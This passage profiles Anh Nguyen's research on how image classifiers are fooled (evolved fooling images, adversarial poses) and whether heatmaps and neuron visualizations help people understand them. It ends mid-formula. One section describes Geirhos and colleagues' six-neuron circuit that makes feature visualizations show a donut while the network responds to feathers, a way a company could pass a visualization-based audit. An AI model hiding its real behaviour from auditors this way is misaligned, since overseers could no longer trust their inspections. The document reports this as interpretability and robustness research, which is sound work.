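# Anh Nguyen on the reliability and explainability of neural networks

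## Who is Anh Nguyen, and why did he come to doubt image classifiers?

Anh Nguyen, who also publishes as Anh Totti Nguyen, is a computer scientist at Auburn University in Alabama. He studies how image-recognizing neural networks fail and whether anyone can explain their decisions. He earned his doctorate at the University of Wyoming under Jeff Clune, and first worked on the subject with Clune and Jason Yosinski, who was then at Cornell University. His Auburn staff page, *Anh Nguyen*, lists him as an associate professor. In 2022 he won a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's most prestigious award for junior faculty, according to McAdory's *AI research leads CSSE assistant professor to NSF CAREER Award* (2022). Nearly all his papers are joint work. By his own account, he is the first or senior (last-named) author of most of those listed on his *Research* page.

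An image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of labels. It gives every label a score, and the scores add up to 1. The top score is its confidence in its answer. Much of the work below uses ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "school bus" and "starfish". A standard ImageNet classifier has to pick one of the 1,000 because it has no label for "none of these".

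Researchers usually test a classifier on new photographs from the same source as the ones it learned from. Nguyen's early work examines how classifiers behave on images from outside that source. A model is brittle if it does well on ordinary inputs but tends to fail when they are changed in ways that would not confuse a person. An adversarial example is an input crafted to cause such a failure. In a famous early case from 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered a photograph of a lion so slightly that no one could see the change, and a network labeled it a library.

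### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), which appeared at a conference in 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched from scratch for images that a classifier would label with high confidence. They had hoped to get recognizable pictures, but they got static and wavy patterns that the networks labeled, with near certainty, as familiar objects. They called these fooling images.

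Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm that keeps an archive of images, one for each label. At each step, it picks an image from the archive, mutates it at random and runs the result through the classifier. If the mutated image scores higher for any label than the image stored for that label, the algorithm replaces the stored image without anyone looking at either one.

The team encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which begin as random noise and mutate independently, so the results stay close to television static. The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color. Because the same formula produces every pixel, regular patterns come easily. A sine function gives repetition, for example, and a Gaussian gives mirror symmetry. Visitors to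 the website Picbreeder had already bred recognizable pictures with CPPNs by choosing the ones they liked, so if evolution against a classifier yields nonsense, the reason is not that CPPNs can't produce recognizable images.

They tried both encodings on LeNet, a handwritten digit classifier with a 0.94% error rate, and on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier whose top prediction is wrong 42.6% of the time.

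| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even in the row with the weakest results, evolution found static images that AlexNet assigned to 45 of the 1,000 classes with at least 99% confidence. Gradient ascent, a separate method, needs access to the network's internals. It calculates how to change each pixel to raise the score for a chosen label, changes them all slightly, and repeats. This method also reached 99.99% confidence, again with mostly unrecognizable images.

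The effect partly carried over between networks. AlexNet and GoogLeNet have different architectures, yet they gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, far more than the 0.1% expected by chance.

To correct these mistakes, the team retrained the network with an extra class for "fooling images" and ran evolution again. On digits, new images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of this. On ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder pictures in the extra class. It had learned to recognize the CPPN drawing style rather than to detect that a picture contains no starfish.

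The team's leading hypothesis is that this happens because of what a classifier learns. A discriminative model learns p(y|X), the probability of label y given image X. In effect, it divides the space of all possible images into regions, and real photographs fill only a small part of each region. An image can lie deep inside the "baseball" region and still be far from any photograph of a baseball, as long as it has something that distinguishes baseballs from the other 999 classes, such as red stitching on white. A generative model would also learn p(X), the probability of the image itself, and could lower its confidence when p(X) is very low. The team could not test this hypothesis because generative models at the time could not handle ImageNet.

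They had one more clue. Many CPPN images repeat a motif over and over, and when the team erased some of the copies, confidence often dropped a little. More fox ears meant more fox. Nguyen later gave a livelier version to the Swiss magazine *Horizons*, which Anthony (2018), in *Auburn researcher shows how artificial intelligence can be fooled*, passes on: add legs to a picture of a zebra and the network tends to become more certain that it is a zebra, even at eight legs. (Animals with the wrong number of legs return in VLMBias, one of his group's later test sets.)

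People in the field knew that networks made silly errors, but Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told *Nature* that "what was a surprise was the type of mistake". The quote appears in the 2019 feature *Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool*, which Portside reposted.

### What people see in the same images

The 2014 paper describes its images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but did not test this on people. Zhou and Firestone did so in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018). They showed 200 people 48 of the CPPN images, each with two labels, one from the machine and one borrowed from another image, and asked which the machine had chosen. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

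People may have been matching only colors, since an orange blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. So the next experiment asked them to choose between the machine's first and second choices, such as bagel and pretzel, and they still tended to choose the first for 71% of the images. When they could choose from all 48 labels, agreement with the machine stayed above chance for 79% of the images. Agreement was also above chance for all eight samples of television static.

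This finding seriously weakens one interpretation of fooling images, that networks respond to features that mean nothing to us. People who know what to look for can evidently see many of these features. Nguyen and his co-authors had already partly conceded this when they remarked on the baseball's stitching and noted that images often make sense once one knows the label. If anything, the finding fits their explanation, because a person forced to choose between labels would look for features that separate one class from another.

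Someone who answers "bagel" only because they must choose a label does not share a classifier's 99.99% confidence that the image shows a bagel. Zhou and Firestone themselves point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, a difference that a classifier cannot express. They doubt that their participants truly recognized most of the images, and they still call adversarial images "dangerous and alarming".

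### Strange poses

One weakness of fooling images as evidence about practical use is that nobody encounters them by accident. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), with Nguyen as senior author, looked for failures that could happen on a road.

They bought 3D models of 30 things found in traffic, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light, and used a renderer (software that turns a 3D scene into a flat picture) to draw them on a plain background. They varied only an object's pose, which is set by three numbers for position and three for rotation, and kept its lighting, texture and shape fixed. To try to make the classifier, Google's Inception-v3, choose a particular wrong label t, they searched for the pose w that maximizes f_t(R(w)), where R draws the picture and f_t is the classifier's score for t. Inception-v3's accuracy was 83.23% on ordinary views of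 the models, compared with 77.45% on ImageNet photographs, so poor rendering does not explain the mistakes they went on to find.

The team compared several ways of searching for poses that the classifier would mislabel. Random sampling, restricted to promising distances, produced a chosen wrong label in 78% of trials. A gradient method that nudges each pose parameter both ways, measures the change in score and adjusts the pose accordingly succeeded in 92%. A renderer built to supply exact derivatives did worst, at 32%, because its gradients were noisy. The success of random sampling shows that the bad poses are common.

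Across random poses, Inception-v3 labeled the median object correctly 3.09% of the time, which is the source of the paper's headline figure that networks misclassify 97% of the pose space. That space is much broader than what a camera sees on a normal drive. It includes every rotation, even upside down, and distances at which the object looks small in the frame. Correct answers clustered at positions near the camera. Many of the misclassified pictures were easy for people to recognize, but the team did not give people the same test.

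The sensitivity test is harder to dismiss. The team began with poses that the network classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 8.02° in pitch, 9.17° in roll and 10.31° in yaw. Some turn of about ten degrees is therefore usually enough to cause an error, though not necessarily every turn of that size.

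The errors also transferred to other networks. When the team tested them on poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with at least 90% confidence, AlexNet failed on 99.9%, ResNet-50 on 99.4%, and YOLOv3, which detects objects in a scene and was trained on a different dataset, on 75.5%. The AlexNet figure is less striking because, in the paper's own retraining experiment, AlexNet got 99.67% of *random* poses of these objects wrong, so the chosen poses could hardly do worse. The networks share a general weakness on unfamiliar views, but they usually made different mistakes, and only 10.1% of AlexNet's wrong labels matched Inception's.

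Retraining had much the same result as in 2014. After AlexNet was trained on strange poses of the 30 objects, its error rate fell to 6.7% on those objects but was still 89.2% on seven objects it had not trained on. Alcorn and colleagues partly blamed photographers, who shoot buses upright and from the front, and suggested building 3D information into the models. They concluded that networks classified images well but were "still far from true *object recognition*".

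### How much of it is framing?

Five years later, work from Nguyen's own group complicated this. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked how many errors arise because the classifier looks at the wrong part of the picture. They cropped each image 324 ways, at 36 zoom levels and nine positions, and counted the image as correctly classified if any one crop got the right label. The accuracy of the best ImageNet-trained network rose from 82.59% to 98.91%. AlexNet, then 11 years old, went from 56.16% to 90.03% on the original ImageNet labels.

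Random guessing would reach 32.4% with 324 tries. With 36 crops, guessing gets only 3.6%, while AlexNet still gets 85.19%. But a classifier's wrong answers tend to be near misses, so changing the picture slightly will often produce the right label whether or not the framing was at fault. Somebody who already knows the answer also has to pick the right crop. When the team built a method that zooms in without knowing the answer, a standard ResNet-50 network's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.13% to 77.50%. Framing matters, but nobody had shown how to get close to 98.91% without knowing the answer.

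On test sets of unusual views and renderings, every ImageNet-trained network stayed below 80% accuracy even with the best crop, and Taesiri and colleagues concluded that such images need better features. They then collected 10,980 images that CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with text, got wrong at every zoom setting. The best classifier they tried on this set reached 39% accuracy, although they estimate that 14.7% of the labels are doubtful.

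### Newer models on unusual views

All of this is history in the sense that the networks are old. The models most people now use are vision language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, revised in 2025, supplied the human comparison that the pose study lacked. They rendered 51 objects upright and rotated, and asked people and models to choose between two names. On the rotated objects:

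| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| Best pure vision network | 70.1% |
| People, 40-millisecond glimpse | 69.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The test is slightly biased against machines, since nearly half the rotated images were included because another network had failed on them. On the rest, the best pure vision network scored 82%. But Gemini matched people on both groups of images. So by 2025 at least one model could name objects in odd poses about as well as people can, and the claim that "neural networks are easily fooled by strange poses" was no longer true in general.

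*4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models could recognize a scene after the viewpoint moved by 45° or more. GPT-5.6 Luna got every trial right when the viewpoint had not moved and 31% when it had, with chance at 25%. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), GPT-5.4 averaged 54.4% over eight tasks about how far an object had turned. Neither test involves naming objects, so neither contradicts the Gemini result. They suggest that a model can learn to name an object from any side without being able to work out how the sides fit together, which is close to the problem raised in the pose study.

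### Cars, hackers and trust

Nguyen's public remarks from 2019 are milder than the titles of his papers. In Business Alabama's *How Much Should You Trust AI?*, he said of networks that can be fooled by small changes that "maybe their decisions are not so trustworthy". But he thought self-driving technology was fairly mature. A car might occasionally make a big mistake and kill someone, he said, yet "under normal conditions they are ok, even safer than humans driving". He offered no figures for this, and tests with fooling images or rendered buses can't settle it. He worried less about accidents than about attackers tampering with the camera's input so that a car ignores a stop sign. He also thought trust should depend on the job. He distinguished moving boxes from driving a car, and left medicine as an open question.

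That article is an unreliable account of the research. It credits the fooling-images paper with the lion and library result, which the paper cites as someone else's. It also quotes Nguyen as saying that a slight rotation can fool a network when "there is only a 3 percent change", but that figure is not in the pose study. The most likely source is the 3.09% of poses that the network classified correctly, though he may have meant a rotation of 10.31°, which is 2.9% of a full circle. Gizmodo made a related mistake when it reported that networks failed 97% of the time after slight changes of position. The 97% figure is for random poses.

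Nguyen told Gizmodo that the current way to make a car reliable was to add other sensors. For vision from images alone, he said there was "no general solution", only the "quick and dirty hack" of more data, which worked but required millions of examples. That may be roughly what happened with Gemini. He also said his group had become more interested in fixing the problem than in finding new ways to fool networks.

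Nguyen saw explanation as part of the fix. *Auburn Engineering researcher developing 3-D framework to test AI algorithms* (Anthony, 2019) reports a $175,000 federal grant to extend the rendering work and quotes him calling explanations that people can understand "crucial in gaining users' trust". An explanation can be post-hoc, computed after the decision for a model not built to be explained. Post-hoc methods include feature visualization, which synthesizes an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, and attribution maps, which are heatmaps scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the output. A model can instead be interpretable by design, computing its decision from the same evidence it shows the user. Nguyen's early work on explanation was post-hoc.

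## What does he think heatmaps and pictures of neurons can explain?

Gradient ascent, the step-by-step search behind some of the fooling images, can also create images that show what a neuron in an artificial network responds to. This is called feature visualization. It resembles an experiment from the 1950s, in which the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from a cell in its brain, and found that the cell fired for a bar of light at a certain angle. In feature visualization, a computer composes the image from scratch. Nguyen worked on this as a doctoral student, and his methods produced some of the most realistic pictures of the time.

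### Drawing what a neuron prefers

The basic method is activation maximization. Let a(x) be a neuron's activation, the number it outputs when the network receives image x. The method searches for

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − R(x)]

where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. Gradient ascent does the searching, starting from random noise. Without the penalty it tends to end in a fooling image. A typical penalty counts differences between neighboring pixels, which suppresses static but does little for the picture as a whole. In their survey of the field, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, show "bell pepper" images with pieces of pepper scattered around the frame.

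The photographs that activate a neuron most are ambiguous, which is one reason to also generate an image from scratch that activates it. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, nobody can tell from the photograph whether the grass matters. If the generated image also has grass in it, the grass probably does matter.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the handmade penalties with a learned image generator. The generator G, a second network, turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Its makers had trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the internal features of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Nguyen's team kept both networks fixed and searched for the code h that maximizes a(G(h)) minus a small penalty on large codes. Changing one number in the code alters many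 pixels together, so the search stays among pictures the generator can produce, and the results looked close to photographs.

A generator trained on photographs might make anything look like a photograph. To check for this, the team trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs had shuffled quarters in the first network, swapped color channels in the second, and blur in the third. The same generator then produced cut-up objects, wrong colors and blur for the neurons that had learned them, and normal pictures for the others. This is good evidence that the pictures are accurate about coarse properties but weaker evidence that they are accurate about details, and the team had picked its search settings by which images looked best.

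The 2016 pictures also changed Nguyen's mind about what classifiers learn. The fooling-images paper had suggested that classifiers often learn only the features that distinguish one class from another. Nguyen and colleagues now concluded that even the last layer captures much of an object's overall structure.

The method's synthetic pictures also suggested real faults, which ordinary experiments confirmed. A network for recognizing activities in video ignored the order of the frames, and shuffling the frames of real videos barely changed its answers. When the team searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", they got branches without birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph, and the network's caption still mentioned one.

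In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged the method's limits. A powerful generator makes misleading pictures more likely, because a feature in the image may come from the generator, the network or both. Networks with different architectures are hard to compare because they need different search settings. A network may also spread a concept over many neurons, so a picture of one neuron can miss it. Nguyen and colleagues called for rigorous ways of evaluating the pictures.

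### Can people rely on the pictures?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people reference images for one feature map, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs that strongly activate the same feature map. Guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. The first experiment had only 10 participants, but a second with 23 gave the same result. Experts did no better than lay people.

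The synthetic images came from a popular 2017 method by Chris Olah and colleagues, so the result isn't a direct test of Nguyen's generator, whose pictures look more like photographs. Still, 82% is well above chance, so the synthetic images were informative, though less so than photos found by a simple search through a collection.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raise a more fundamental objection in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built a small circuit of six neurons that can sit inside an ordinary network. One neuron detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image, which is easy because the search that produces the synthetic images starts from noise. The circuit passes on the signal of a neuron that responds to, say, feathers when the input is a photograph, and the signal of a donut neuron when it is synthetic. Anyone who visualizes the circuit's output therefore sees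 a donut, though on photographs it responds only to feathers. Applying the trick to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

This matters for audits because a company with something to hide could pass a test based on activation maximization. The 2019 survey had suggested including the method in tests of AI applications, and Geirhos and colleagues cite that suggestion as a reason to study deliberate manipulation. The company would have to alter its network on purpose, so the team also examined an unaltered one. In the first two thirds of its layers, the activity produced by photographs of a class resembled the activity from that class's synthetic image about as much as it resembled the activity from photographs of unrelated things. The similarity to the synthetic image rose only in the last third.

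Their third argument is mathematical. At best, activation maximization finds the highest point of a function, which reveals very little about the rest of it. If nothing else is known about the network, then for any neuron f there is another possible neuron f′ that has the same maximum and minimum, at the same images, but behaves very differently elsewhere. No method of interpreting those images can distinguish f from f′. In the worst case, a person who uses them to predict the neuron's response does no better than someone who always guesses halfway between the minimum and the maximum.

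The theorem is compatible with Borowski's 82%, because her team deliberately picked test photographs from the extremes of activation, where a picture of the maximum should help most, while the theorem covers everything in between. The theorem also rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that the pictures usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploring and not for confirming, which is how Nguyen's team used them on the bird captions. The older problem of legibility also remains. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) propose a new method because, they write, current ones often produce unrecognizable images.

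### How a heatmap is made

Feature visualization concerns what a neuron responds to in general. An attribution map concerns one decision about one image. The simplest way to make one is to cover part of the image, run the classifier again and record how far its score falls. Suppose a classifier is 0.90 confident that a photograph shows a tennis ball, and we gray out one quarter at a time (the numbers are invented):

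| Quarter covered | Confidence | Attribution (drop) |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Top right | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Bottom left | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Bottom right | 0.91 | −0.01 |

The heatmap would be brightest at the top right. The bottom right counts very slightly against "tennis ball", since hiding it raises the score. In practice, a small patch slides over the image a few pixels at a time. Some other methods use the image gradient instead of a patch. The gradient measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score.

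All of this depends on choices the user must make, such as patch size. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested how much such choices affect seven well-known methods, using 1,735 images and four classifiers. When a tennis ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map because they never hid enough of the ball to change the classifier's output. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches marked an area bigger than the ball. The user therefore needs to know the object's size to choose a suitable patch.

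Some of this is reasonable, since hiding a large area and hiding a small one are different experiments. The changes in maps from LIME, a popular method that hides random sets of image regions, are harder to justify. Those maps changed with the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a program's random choices. Making the sliding patch one pixel wider or narrower left the maps looking almost the same, but their scores for locating the object varied by about 10% of the average.

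Bansal and colleagues found that a common smoothing technique for removing noise from heatmaps made one network's maps look more like those of a different network. Smoothing can therefore make a map less specific to the network it is meant to explain.

### Do heatmaps help people catch mistakes?

A heatmap could be stable and still be useless to the person looking at it. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested how useful heatmaps were to 320 lay participants, recruited online, and 11 experts. The first author is Giang Nguyen, then at KAIST in South Korea and later a doctoral student at Auburn.

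Each participant saw an image, a ResNet-34 classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and had to decide whether the label was right. One group saw nothing more. Two groups also got an attribution map, made by either GradCAM, which uses gradients, or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of the image that best supports the label. A fourth group got a heatmap of the most eye-catching object, made by a program that does not use the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were most similar to the image, as measured by the classifier's features. These "nearest neighbors" are an example-based explanation.

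Half the lay participants judged ImageNet pictures and half judged Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds that most people can't tell apart. Each set had 150 images that the classifier got right, 150 that it got wrong and 150 adversarial images that it also got wrong. Every participant answered 40 questions, of which 10 served to weed out people who weren't paying attention. Average accuracy was:

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dogs |
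|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| + GradCAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| + Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| + Eye-catching object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| + Three nearest neighbors | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbors scored highest, and the differences among the heatmaps could have been due to chance. On dogs, people did significantly worse with either nearest neighbors or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs.

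The likely reason is that explanations persuade people to accept the classifier's answer even when it is wrong. On the unaltered dog photographs, people shown only a confidence score caught 41.71% of the classifier's errors, compared with 33.01% for those shown nearest neighbors and 32.48% for those shown Extremal Perturbation heatmaps. The heatmaps typically highlighted a large part of the dog rather than the features that distinguish its breed, and the neighbors often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the true one.

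Heatmaps look more useful if one excludes the adversarial images and weights the rest by how often they occur in practice. The team compared people with an automatic rule that accepts a label whenever confidence passes a threshold. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.79% of the time, people with the confidence score 84.79%, and people with the best heatmap 88.77%. But people with the map that ignores the classifier also beat the rule by about six points or more, which suggests that part of the benefit came from highlighting the object rather than explaining the decision.

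On dogs, the rule reached 81.14%, and people did worse with every heatmap. The abstract concludes that attribution maps hurt the team compared with AI alone. This slightly overstates the maps' effect, since people who saw only the confidence score also fell short, at 76.45%, so adding people lowered accuracy even without a map. Only the nearest-neighbor group beat the rule, with 82.88%, and its readiness to accept labels would have helped, because most labels are right in practice.

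The six experts who saw nearest neighbors averaged 76.67% on ImageNet, and the five who saw GradCAM averaged 68.00%. The groups are too small for this difference to be strong evidence.

Researchers grade heatmaps with three standard automatic scores, which check whether the bright area falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. The study found that these scores had little correlation with people's accuracy, so a method can score higher without helping anyone. The correlation was at most 0.22 for GradCAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. The test used only images that the classifier had labeled correctly, so it did not cover how well people catch the classifier's errors.

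In his slides *About my research*, Giang Nguyen sums up the study as showing that attribution maps "do not help users make better decisions". The data on ordinary ImageNet photographs don't support a claim that strong.

### When "where" is the answer

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) gave 1,150 participants a different task. Participants studied a classifier's decisions, some with the help of heatmaps, and then predicted its decisions on new images without heatmaps. One classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, people who had trained without heatmaps predicted its decisions correctly 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those who had trained with GradCAM. Heatmaps also helped with a classifier of leaves, where the best method raised accuracy from 78.6%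 to 86.3%.

No method gave an overall improvement on ImageNet pictures, half of which the classifier had mislabeled. This setting was the closest to the 2021 study. The two results are consistent if heatmaps are good at showing which part of a picture a classifier uses but poor at showing what it detects there. Highlighting the snow fully explains the husky classifier's decision, but highlighting the dog doesn't help explain how a classifier tells two similar breeds apart. Like Nguyen's group, Colin and colleagues found that automatic scores did not predict which maps would help people. The scores Colin's group examined measure whether a map reflects what drives the classifier.

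Vision language models make the problem harder because they produce an answer word by word, and each word may depend on a different part of the image or on none of it. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, compute a separate heatmap for each word and give little weight to words that depend mostly on grammar, such as "the". They report consistent gains on automatic scores, but these gains don't show whether the maps help people judge an answer.

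Xiong, Jin and Sinha (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used a stricter check. They edited X-rays to find cases where the region marked by an expert caused the model's answer, and kept only those. Across six open models, 11 existing attribution methods often failed to find that region. The team's own method, MedFocus, did substantially better. So Nguyen's doubts also apply to newer models, at least for existing methods, but the MedFocus result suggests the failure may not be permanent.

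### What Nguyen kept using

Nguyen kept working on attribution after 2021. He is the last author of *gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a heatmap method for CLIP. An earlier method, ScoreCAM, combines all 3,072 channels of a layer in CLIP. gScoreCAM keeps only the 300 with the highest gradients (Chen's project page, *gScoreCAM, What objects is CLIP looking at?*). It locates objects about as well and runs 8 to 10 times faster. The main test was object detection, which is close to the kind of automatic score that his group had just found to be a poor guide to whether a method helps people. But location is a sensible thing to measure when the goal is to find out which object CLIP responds to in a crowded scene.

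Nguyen also gave a talk, *Image Gradients for Understanding and Improving Neural Networks*, at VinAI, a Vietnamese AI company, in late 2020 or after. He calls the image gradient a "powerful, indispensable tool" in the abstract and lists uses including making adversarial examples, visualizing neurons, training more robust networks and interpreting decisions. Most of these are jobs for researchers. His skepticism is best read as doubt that heatmaps help ordinary users make better decisions, though this is an inference from the papers and he is not on record as saying it.

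He was more pessimistic about explaining AI in general. He told the website Freethink that the field was "far from solving it", and that a model that works marvelously will probably not be interpretable. *SAM* contains one example of such a trade-off. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial noise gave heatmaps whose accuracy scores varied much less when settings changed, but the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet was 50.94% and 56.25%, against 68.86% and 75.59% for the ordinary versions. This result comes from one kind of training, so it doesn't prove that every understandable model must be weak. Nguyen's group later tested the supposed trade-off more directly by building classifiers that decide by comparing examples.

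## What kind of explanation does he prefer, and does it help people?

A heatmap computed after a decision may not show what the classifier actually used. A model that is interpretable by design should not raise that doubt. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made an influential case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). She argues that explaining black boxes (models whose workings people can't follow) is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that high-stakes fields such as criminal justice and healthcare need models that are interpretable in the first place. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends always aiming for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box when making such decisions. Rudin takes the same position in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*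 (2026), an AIhub interview about "why we don't need black boxes".

Nguyen's group moved in the same direction. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) warn that explanations produced after a decision can be "highly unfaithful" and call their own approach "inherently interpretable". The first author, Giang Nguyen, later made "explain-then-answer" the theme of a dissertation that Anh Nguyen supervised. In that dissertation, *Transforming the black-box decision-making of AI models into explain-then-answer processes*, Giang Nguyen (2025) writes that interpretability need not reduce performance. Because these statements come from a joint paper and a student's dissertation, they show where the group's work was heading but not how firmly Anh Nguyen himself holds Rudin's view.

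### Classifying by matching patches

The 2022 classifiers label a new image in four steps:

1. A ResNet-50 network turns the new image and every training image into lists of 2,048 numbers. The program keeps the 50 training images whose lists are most similar to the new one.
2. It divides the new image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and finds corresponding patches in each of the 50.
3. It re-ranks the 50 by how well their five best pairs of patches match.
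4. The top 20 vote. The most common label wins, and its share of the votes is the confidence.

The user sees up to five of the training images that voted for the winning class, with boxes around the matched patches. There are two versions. EMD-Corr compares all 2,401 possible pairs of patches and finds the way to turn one set into the other with the least total change. CHM-Corr uses an existing matching network to pair up the patches, then measures how similar the patches in each pair are.

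Comparing patches can correct errors caused by the background. When the program compared only whole images, it labeled a picture of an ibex against the sky "parachute" because the clouds resembled those in parachute photographs. CHM-Corr matched mostly parts of the animal and labeled the picture correctly.

The table compares the accuracy (%) of the original network, a vote without patch matching, and the two new classifiers:

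| Test images | ResNet-50 | Vote only | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.40 |
| Birds (200 species) | 85.83 | 85.46 | 84.98 | 83.27 |
| Artworks and renderings | 36.17 | 36.18 | 37.75 | 37.62 |
| Sketches | 24.09 | 24.72 | 25.36 | 25.61 |
| Adversarial noise | 5.93 | 7.59 | 8.16 | 8.10 |
| "Toaster" patch | 55.04 | 59.30 | 59.43 | 59.86 |

The new classifiers lose one to three points of accuracy on familiar kinds of images and gain one to five on unfamiliar ones. The largest gain is on photographs with an adversarial patch designed to make ResNet-50 label them "toaster". Nearly all of that gain comes from voting, and a patch aimed at ResNet-50's output should work less well on a classifier that computes its label differently. Patch matching contributes more on artworks and sketches, but accuracy there stays low.

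### Whether the boxes helped

The team then tested the explanations on lay participants, with about 60 people for each method and set of images. The task, as in the 2021 heatmap study, was to judge whether a label was right. Half the labels were wrong. Average accuracy (%) was:

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, confidence only | 81.56 | 65.50 |
| Vote only, similar images | 75.76 | 64.75 |
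| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.72 | 64.12 |
| EMD-Corr, with boxes | 78.87 | 67.64 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.56 | 65.72 |
| CHM-Corr, with boxes | 77.23 | 69.72 |

On birds, adding the boxes to CHM-Corr's explanations raised accuracy by four points. People using CHM-Corr caught 53.45% of its errors, while people who saw only ResNet-50's confidence caught 41.22% of that network's errors. On ImageNet, where most people already know the objects, the boxes made no significant difference. People with no explanation did best there, though this comparison is loose because each classifier's users judged a different set of images.

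The paper also claims better "human-AI team accuracy" in its title. In these teams, the classifier decides the cases it is confident about, and people decide the rest with its help. On ImageNet, this raised CHM-Corr's accuracy by 2.53 points, to 87.89%, but it also raised ResNet-50's by 2.52 points, to 88.63%, with no explanations. The ResNet-50 team was also the most accurate on birds. So the experiment shows that dividing the work can improve accuracy, but not that the explanations caused the improvement.

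### Similar to a network, or to a person?

All of this depends on how the network measures similarity, which can differ from how people judge it. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed this for ProtoPNet, a classifier that Rudin helped design and that compares parts of an image with learned examples. Specially crafted noise or JPEG compression artifacts could distort its comparisons and make its decisions incoherent. A user who reads "this part looks like that part" will assume a resemblance that people can see, but the network may be responding to something else.

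Hoffmann and colleagues did not test Nguyen's classifiers, but some of his group's results suggest the same conclusion. In one version of CHM-Corr, the 2022 team replaced the automatically chosen patches with five body parts that bird guides use, such as the beak and tail. Accuracy on birds fell from 83.27% to about 81.5%. The automatic patches sometimes lay on the background, so the network did best with patches that a birdwatcher would not always check. The boxes accurately show which patches the program compared, but not why it found them similar.

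### Showing the other candidates

Similar images can mislead people even when the comparison is sound, as photographs of look-alike dog breeds did in the 2021 study. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by showing people the nearest example from each of several likely classes, so that they can see the alternatives.

The same examples can improve the classifier's answer. The method takes the ten labels that an existing classifier C rates highest. For each label i, it finds the most similar training image nᵢ. A second network, the comparator S, estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 whether the new image x and nᵢ belong to the same class. The new score is

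score(i) = Cᵢ(x) × S(x, nᵢ)

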